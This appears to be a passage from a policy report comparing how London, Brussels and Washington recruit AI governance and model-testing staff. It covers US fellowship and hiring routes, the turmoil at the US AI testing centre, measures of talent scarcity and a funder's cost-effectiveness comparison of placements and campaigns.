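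Agencies can also ask for direct-hire authority when they face a severe shortage of candidates. They still advertise the job, but can skip scoring and ranking applicants and giving preference to military veterans. NIST, the government's measurement and standards institute, used this authority to recruit a researcher to develop new ways to evaluate AI and brief officials on the results.

Some people work for the US government part-time as "special government employees", who can serve for up to 130 days a year and often keep an outside job. David Sacks, an investor, advised President Trump on AI this way in 2025. The arrangement is similar to Matt Clifford's part-time appointment in London, and critics worry about the same conflicts of interest.

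A new US president fills about 4,000 political posts, roughly 1,300 of which need Senate approval. Britain had 159 special advisers in March 2026. Allowing for population, the United States has about five times as many political posts. They also extend much further into the departments, so an American appointee may run an office of career staff, which a British special adviser can't do.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

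The Trump administration began by closing routes into Washington. In February 2025 it ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with postgraduate degrees into government since the 1970s. Less than two weeks later it closed 18F, a team of technologists who built digital services for agencies.

The federal government started recruiting again in December 2025, when its personnel office launched Tech Force, a scheme to hire 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year jobs across government. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, the office later extended it to cybersecurity. Agencies recruit from a shared pool of candidates instead of each running its own competition. Most of these jobs are likely to involve building and securing government systems, so Tech Force has more in common with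 Britain's Incubator for AI than with AISI.

The fellowships survived, with some changes. AAAS piloted placements outside government with six members of its 2025–26 class. It also announced a group of AI fellows in Congress for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). Horizon created its senior level for 2027 and opened a separate programme to place experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

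The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, has had a much worse year. It is part of NIST, and its staff test the leading companies' models under voluntary agreements. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

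In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials at CAISSI, the testing agency, would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity chiefs. By November CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which put the agency's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISSI's findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the agency more attention and money.

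AISI moved closer to its own head of government in the same year but still publishes test results, so a scientist who needs publications for a later academic job has a strong reason to prefer London.

CAISSI isn't a realistic option at the moment. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, lists six teams, from cyber to chemistry and biology, and none was hiring. One team still takes part in a research associateship scheme run through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August. An earlier NIST page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, also mentioned guest researcher arrangements, so academics may want to ask whether these continue.

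### London, Brussels and Washington compared

| | London | Brussels | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Almost all nationalities for most technical jobs at AISI; mainly British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens for policy jobs | EU citizens for AI Office contracts | US citizens at CAISSI; citizens and some immigrants who arrived as children at TechCongress |
| Who pays in the first year | Usually the department | The EU for its staff, a home ministry for secondees, Talos for many think tank placements | Often a charity or scientific society; the agency for direct hires |
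| Time from application to start | Median of 25 to 69 days to hire in most departments in 2024; vetting can add to this | About 4 to 15 months after the deadline in the AI Office's 2026 call | About 6 months at TechCongress and 10 at Horizon for 2027 |
| Technical pay | £65,000–£145,000 at AISI in July 2026 (about $87,000–$193,000) | About €50,000–€74,000 after tax in the AI Office's 2024 examples, including family allowances | $78,000 to over $190,000 for fellows in 2027; federal pay ceiling of about $250,000 |
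| Dependence on elections | Low for officials, high for special advisers | Low for AI Office staff, high for cabinets and MEPs' assistants | High for political appointees, moderate for many others |
| Networks that help people get in | GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, and contacts at AI companies | Talos, think tanks, national ministries | Horizon, TechCongress and AAAS alumni, party contacts, think tanks |

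The figure for the federal pay ceiling comes from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. The institute argues that this is only a fraction of what even an average AI specialist can earn in industry. Washington therefore struggles, like London and Brussels, to compete with AI companies, but it can pay senior people somewhat more.

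Citizenship rules are stricter in Washington than in London. An American engineer can join AISI, as Xander Davies did, but a British engineer can't join CAISI. None of the three candidates described earlier could take a job there or a TechCongress place. They could apply to American think tanks, which can employ any foreigner with permission to work, or to GovAI's Washington fellowship. *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* stressed working with both parties. Someone who can't stay in the United States afterwards would probably gain more from GovAI's London programme.

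Elections affect even Americans who avoid political jobs. A Horizon fellow who starts at an agency in summer 2027 and stays for a second year would still be there when the next president takes office in January 2029, and the agency's new leadership might drop the fellow's project. Career officials also have less job security than they did. A rule that the administration completed in February 2026 lets the president remove the usual protection against dismissal from career posts that influence policy. The administration estimated that there were about 50,000 such posts.

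TechCongress fellows can reduce this risk by working for either party. According to TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), one 2025 fellow who found a permanent job in Congress advises Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, on AI and export controls. Another assists Representative Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat, on consumer protection and new technologies. A fellow whose member loses an election can look for work with hundreds of other members of Congress, who each hire their own staff.

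### What Europe could copy

Outside funding for government placements could work in London. American law generally bans private payments to federal employees for their government work, but the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets organisations keep paying staff they lend to the government. Congress has a separate exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow, which may be one reason TechCongress stresses its programme's educational side. Britain could do the same without a new law, because departments can take people on secondment for a limited period without an open competition. The Meta-funded scheme at the Alan Turing Institute has already put outside experts in a government team.

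The British Parliament also has a small equivalent. Its science office, POST, hosts doctoral students for about three months, usually with funding from research councils or scientific societies. A funder could offer to extend these placements to a year and reserve some for AI. But the government drafts most British laws, so a fellow in Parliament would have fewer chances to write one than a fellow in Congress.

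Brussels is harder because the Commission's seconded experts normally have to come from a public administration, and its staff can't accept outside pay without permission. Its rules allow case-by-case exceptions for experts from universities and non-profit research organisations. A charity that wants to place people in the AI Office could try to arrange a secondment through a university, though the Commission might well refuse if the money came from a donor with a position on AI regulation.

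The European Parliament seems more open to externally funded fellows. Its members must declare any staff support they receive from third parties, which implies that such support is allowed. A fellow in an MEP's office could work on amendments directly, whereas Talos fellows at think tanks can only send them in. But many members would be wary of an assistant paid by an American foundation after the 2022 corruption scandal, in which Belgian police found bags of cash linked to MEPs. European donors would make the idea easier to defend.

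London already largely has direct hiring, through AISI's class approvals. The AI Office can't simply do the same, because EU staff law requires a selection procedure for contract agents, and changing that law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. If the current rules allow it, the office could more easily borrow from Tech Force and assess a group of candidates before it has vacancies for them.

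Britain would need a new act of Parliament to create a large layer of political appointees. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires civil servants to be selected on merit, with special advisers as the main political exception. The EU's staff rules also require recruitment on merit and confine most political appointments to the cabinets. Even if Europe could copy the American system, it would probably lose some of the officials who know most about AI whenever power changed hands.

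Horizon's training could be copied outside the United States without any legal change. Its fellows keep their jobs while they train and start their placements only after a host accepts them, which makes it easier for people with families to apply. Talos fellows can already study part-time, but the eight weeks between their first session and the Brussels trip leave less time to find a host.

Each fellow on Horizon's standard track receives $130,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Matching this pay for ten fellows would cost a funder $1.5 million a year before selection and training, more than half of Talos's entire 2026 budget. A European programme could pay less, since government salaries are lower, but it would still need to offer enough to attract experienced engineers.

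### Whether Washington's pipeline is stronger

Washington is clearly better at getting outsiders into a first job in government. Khan reports in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress placed 15 fellows in January 2026, all of them in congressional offices or committees. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advertisement that year that it was training and placing 35 people, some of whom will have gone to think tanks. The combined total of 50 is about the number Talos expects to train each year, so the American advantage comes less from the size of these two programmes than from where their fellows work.

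It is much less certain that Washington keeps more people. Horizon says over 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government, while Talos reports 70 per cent for roles in AI policy and safety. But Horizon's figure may include people at think tanks and people working on biotechnology or other subjects. Horizon also recruits many fellows with several years' experience, who would find jobs more easily than recent graduates whatever their training.

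TechCongress's success rate depends on which jobs count as success. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, of whom 35 (27 per cent) had become full-time congressional staff. It says elsewhere that about a third of fellows stay in government, either in Congress or the executive branch. Another third go to think tanks and other civil society organisations, and the rest return to industry in roles more closely connected to policy. Counting civil society as well as government would therefore put the success rate at about 67 per cent, and adding the industry jobs would bring it close to 100 per cent.

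Even the strictest of these figures doesn't measure how long people stay. A fellow who took a job in Congress for six months and one who stayed for ten years both count as staff. TechCongress, like Talos, hasn't published a comparison of its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

Still, 35 permanent staff is a useful result because a member's office may have only one or two people covering technology. No European programme has published a comparable count of alumni who took permanent jobs in a legislature.

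The American route looks weakest for people who want to test models. Fellows can learn how Congress works and then compete for jobs in hundreds of offices, but CAISI is small, has no vacancies or permanent director and, like AISI, has no basis in statute. Until CAISI starts hiring again, Americans who want to test models for a government will also have to watch for vacancies in London.

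## Judging where talent is scarcest

CAISI had no vacancies in autumn 2026 and AISI had no technical vacancies in late November, yet people who run AI safety organisations say they can't find the staff they need. Both can be true, because some employers may lack the money to hire suitable applicants while others get many applicants but none who are suitable.

### Five measures of scarcity

A type of worker is scarce if employers with a vacancy and the money to fill it can't find a suitable person within a reasonable time. Five measures help to check this.

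| Measure | How to work it out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time a post stays empty | Days from the first advertisement to the start date | A slow procedure looks like a shortage |
| Qualified applicants per post | Applicants the employer would have accepted, divided by posts | Employers often publish only total applications |
| Pay gap | Salary in the best alternative job, minus the offer | It matters only for people who could get the alternative job |
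| Early departures | Share of recruits who leave within, say, two years | Short contracts and family moves push it up |
| Hiring managers' opinions | Ask which posts they struggle to fill | Most employers in every sector complain |

The number of qualified applicants is the most useful of these and the hardest to find out. A funder can roughly estimate it by asking an employer how good the runner-up for its last vacancy was. If the runner-up could have done the job almost as well as the person hired, one more trained applicant would have made little difference. Pal (2026) argues in *No good AI governance without good measurement* that governments need better data on the AI workforce.

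Hiring managers' complaints are easy to collect, but they need to be compared with those in other sectors. In March 2026 Kroet reported that 72 per cent of managers across all sectors were struggling to recruit, up from about 40 per cent in 2006. The figure was 75 per cent in IT and 83 per cent in Germany. An AI regulator that reports trouble recruiting is in the same position as most employers, unless it can identify particular jobs that stayed empty.

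### A shortage of people or a shortage of posts

A team can be too small because suitable people don't apply, because nobody has paid for more posts, or because the employer's rules or procedures keep people out. Training and higher pay can bring in more applicants. More posts require a bigger budget, which means persuading ministers or, in Brussels, national governments and the European Parliament. Nationality rules and slow procedures will keep excluding people, however many apply, until somebody changes them.

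AISI had no vacancies in November, which suggests it is short of posts, at least for the moment. It is harder to tell what the AI Office is short of. It left two senior jobs empty for 18 months or more, although dozens of people applied for one of them. It has also planned posts before it had the money for them, and next year's recruitment still depends on the 2027 budget. A New York Times article that Uuk summarised in October blamed both staffing and budget constraints for hampering enforcement, which doesn't help a funder decide which to tackle.

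MATS Research found a similar mixture among AI safety organisations. Technical teams often lacked people senior enough to supervise new staff, even when they had money. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

### How much the research covers governance and Europe

80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders in 2025 and asked which people were hardest to find. The answers included good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety. The respondents thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty. The shortage of European citizens fits the AI Office's difficulties with nationality, but 80,000 Hours didn't publish how many leaders gave each answer, or how many of them work on governance or in Europe, so two or three people might have been enough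 to put European citizens on the list.

Job advertisements provide a larger sample. Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, and about 24 per cent of them called for policy skills. Public institutions posted 386, of which 215 were at AISI. Most of the 386 were in the United States or Britain, and only a few were in the EU. A third of AISI's postings called for software engineering, compared with 12 per cent of those at other public institutions.

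These numbers measure demand, so a post that attracted fifty good applicants counts the same as one that stayed empty for a year. One advertisement can cover dozens of hires, as the AI Office's July call did, and jobs that organisations fill privately do not appear on the board.

The MATS interviews come closer to explaining why posts are hard to fill. MATS Research spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, mainly about technical safety, and warns that it held fewer interviews on governance. Employers said many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works and can't learn it from reading alone. The examples were American, such as the difference between Congress and the executive branch, but an engineer unfamiliar with the Council of the EU would have the same problem in Brussels.

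BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that employers wanted people who could lead work without much supervision, and that a typical "policy lead" had worked directly with government. BlueDot ends by recommending its own course, so it has an interest in presenting a lack of knowledge about AI risk as the main barrier.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review compiled in spring 2026 from about three years of documents, is the broadest source. It found "close to zero" public information on hiring needs at governance organisations, and its conclusions about governance are its least certain. The most thorough public account dated from 2023, before the AI Office existed. Some newer, unpublished data pointed to a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The review relies heavily on material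 from MATS, so its agreement with MATS adds little evidence.

### Senior managers

Employers complain most consistently about a lack of senior managers. In a 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours reported that two surveys, one of them its own, had found senior management and operations jobs the hardest to fill. The examples included chief operating officers and chiefs of staff, who take on some of a chief executive's work.

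Funders have the same difficulty. Coefficient Giving says its biggest constraint is "people, not funding", and each grantmaker on its global risks team is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. In a discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its staff said it could hire only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced managers.

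Employers cause part of the shortage of managers. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety organisations often reject experienced professionals early for knowing too little about the subject or the organisation's priorities. Many prefer to promote junior staff who already share their way of thinking. They may have good reasons, but this means they are short of managers with a particular outlook rather than managers in general.

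Most of this evidence comes from charities. Governments can draw on a much larger workforce, and AISI replaced its director the month he left. The long search for a head of the AI Office's safety unit is the best counterexample, though a slow procedure could explain some of the delay.

### Technologists who can work in government

Government pay makes these technologists hard to recruit, but some governments have managed it quickly. According to the Centre for Future Generations, AISI hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI laboratories within three months of being founded. Its American counterpart recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as head of AI safety in a similar time. The AI Office, which was recruiting from the same profession, took far longer to fill its senior scientific posts. AISI had more freedom over pay and nationality.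 This suggests that more flexible hiring terms can bring in technologists sooner than training new ones would.

The type of technologist also matters. The AI Office's safety unit already has cybersecurity specialists, but it may struggle to keep them. The Linux Foundation's *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report* (2026) found that 48 per cent of European organisations were short of cybersecurity staff, 14 percentage points more than in the rest of the world.

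### EU citizens with experience of advanced AI

For the AI Office, the scarcest people are probably EU citizens who have worked on the most advanced models and would move to Brussels. The think tank interface has done the most detailed work on how many there might be.

In *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (2025), interface and CEPS compared online profiles with job advertisements and sorted both into three tiers: people who know how to use AI tools, software and data professionals, and researchers and engineers who build advanced AI systems. The top tier made up 24 per cent of AI vacancies but only 15 per cent of the AI workforce. On average, there was fewer than one top-tier person for every two top-tier vacancies, while many countries had about one person per vacancy in the middle tier.

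The think tank warns that this ratio doesn't measure a shortage. It divides the number of people with the right skills in April 2024, including those happy in their jobs, by the number of vacancies posted over the previous year, many of which employers had presumably filled by then. It also counts regulators' and companies' vacancies together.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), the newer paper from interface, reports that Germany had more than 17,000 top-tier AI professionals in September 2025, including over 3,000 in Munich and 2,850 in Berlin. Munich, Berlin and Amsterdam were the only EU cities among the world's 25 largest centres of AI talent, so the AI Office has to persuade many of its best candidates to move.

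About half of Germany's AI workers took their first degree there. If the same share of the top tier are German citizens, the top tier includes about 8,500 Germans. The AI Office would need to attract one in 425 of them to hire 20. The 8,500 is a cautious estimate of the pool, because some of the others will be citizens of other EU countries.

Those odds don't sound impossible, but Siddhi Pal of interface told Transformer that the pool of European nationals was "very small". The difference probably comes from how the pool is defined. The top tier includes anyone who builds advanced machine learning systems, such as an engineer who teaches cars to recognise pedestrians, and few of them will have tested a large language model for dangerous abilities. The classification is also uncertain, because a language model sorted the profiles and got 80 of 100 test profiles right.

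Citizenship rules shrink the pool further. International staff make up 30 per cent of Europe's AI workforce, by interface's estimate, and the AI Office can't employ those without an EU passport.

Migration may be starting to ease the shortage. Kroet cites a mapping in which Europe had about 30 per cent more AI talent per person than the United States, but a net loss of senior professionals. In 2024 interface found that Europe was losing significant talent to the United States. By September 2025, for the first time in interface's data, more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. It is unclear how many of those moving to Europe hold EU passports or come from a leading laboratory.

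A general course on AI risk wouldn't do much to bring the Commission more testers, because the people who could do the job already understand the models. They need a reason to accept lower pay in Brussels. The Commission could also let some testers work from Munich or Amsterdam, if its rules allowed it.

### Lawyers who understand models

The evidence is thinnest for lawyers. Only 44 of the 3,654 postings on 80,000 Hours' job board called for legal skills, and 27 of those also called for policy skills. Law firms and competition authorities wouldn't normally advertise there, so the low count doesn't prove that such lawyers are plentiful or that few employers want them.

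European companies posted one AI governance job for every seven jobs building AI, according to a count reported in KRDO's *The AI governance confidence gap*. Fewer than three in ten of the governance advertisements mentioned the AI Act. The count came from a vendor and is a rough guide at best, but it doesn't suggest that companies are competing fiercely for specialists in the Act.

That could change once the AI Office opens formal cases. Companies under investigation would want lawyers with the same knowledge as the officials questioning them, and could pay much more. For now, a lawyer with two years' experience in digital regulation who learns how model testing works is a strong candidate, but there is no public evidence that employers have looked for such people and failed to find them.

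### The surplus of beginners

Junior applicants, by contrast, are plentiful. The spring 2026 review counted roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. Another 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Even if all these graduates held EU passports, the 40 or so posts planned at the AI Office for 2027 could take only a small fraction of them.

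Many applicants may still be unable to do the available jobs. At least a few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements. Employers can therefore have a surplus of junior applicants and still be short of ones they consider ready.

The lack of senior staff also makes the surplus of junior candidates worse. According to MATS Research, an organisation with no time to supervise beginners hires only people who need little help, and relies on references from colleagues it trusts. An experienced manager could allow the organisation to hire several juniors, if it could afford their salaries.

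Employers told MATS Research that they expect AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. But funders would take a risk by abandoning beginners altogether, because today's beginners will be the senior staff of the 2030s. The Linux Foundation found that AI had a slight negative effect on entry-level technical hiring in Europe, and warned that this could lead to a shortage of experienced people later. Its figures cover the whole technology sector, so the effect on governance jobs may differ.

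### How a funder might spend €1 million

Suppose a funder wants more capable people overseeing AI in Europe. It could pay for 50 junior placements at €20,000 each, or 20 senior ones at €50,000. These prices assume a programme has already paid to find and train the fellows. The funder could also pay for a campaign for more government posts, such as the roughly 50 extra the AI Office might need to reach 160 people supervising general-purpose AI.

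As with the cost of the Talos Fellowship, what matters is how many extra people each option adds. The calculation starts from these assumptions:

- 80 per cent of fellows stay in the field. The spring 2026 review gives this as a rough figure for fellowships, but its author suspects that the real one may be lower.
- A quarter of the juniors who stay are extra, because so many others want the same jobs. For seniors the share is half. Both shares are guesses.
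- A senior counts the same as a junior.
- The campaign has a 10 per cent chance of winning the 50 posts, and 80 per cent of those posts would go to extra people. These are guesses too.

The junior placements then add 50 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 10 people. The senior placements add 20 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8, and the campaign adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 4 on average. Each later row of the table changes one assumption.

| Change | Junior placements | Senior placements | Campaign |
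|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| A senior counts as two juniors | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Half of the juniors who stay are extra | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Only 40 per cent of juniors stay, because there are few vacancies | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| The campaign has a 30 per cent chance | 10 | 8 | 12 |

On the starting assumptions, senior placements are the better use of money if a senior is worth more than 1.25 juniors. But Talos's senior placements in Brussels pay €60,000 a year, so €1 million would cover only 16, and each senior would have to be worth about 1.6 juniors. A senior who can supervise two or three beginners is probably worth that much, but one who spends the year learning the basics of AI may not be.

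The campaign matches the junior placements if it has a 25 per cent chance of success. Think tanks are already pressing for these posts, so another €1 million might add little. The money would probably achieve more if spent before governments settle the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. However, a permanent post outlasts the first person who holds it, so the table understates the value of a successful campaign.

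In smaller capitals, capable campaigners may be harder to find than the money to fund them. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* listed policy advice and advocacy in neglected countries among the activities for which funders don't receive promising applications.

The best choice also depends on the city. In London, campaigning for more posts makes more sense as long as AISI has no technical vacancies. In Brussels, where the AI Office hopes to recruit about 40 people in 2027, the funder could pay experienced EU citizens to spend a year at a think tank before applying. It would be sensible to fund two or three first and see whether the office hires them.
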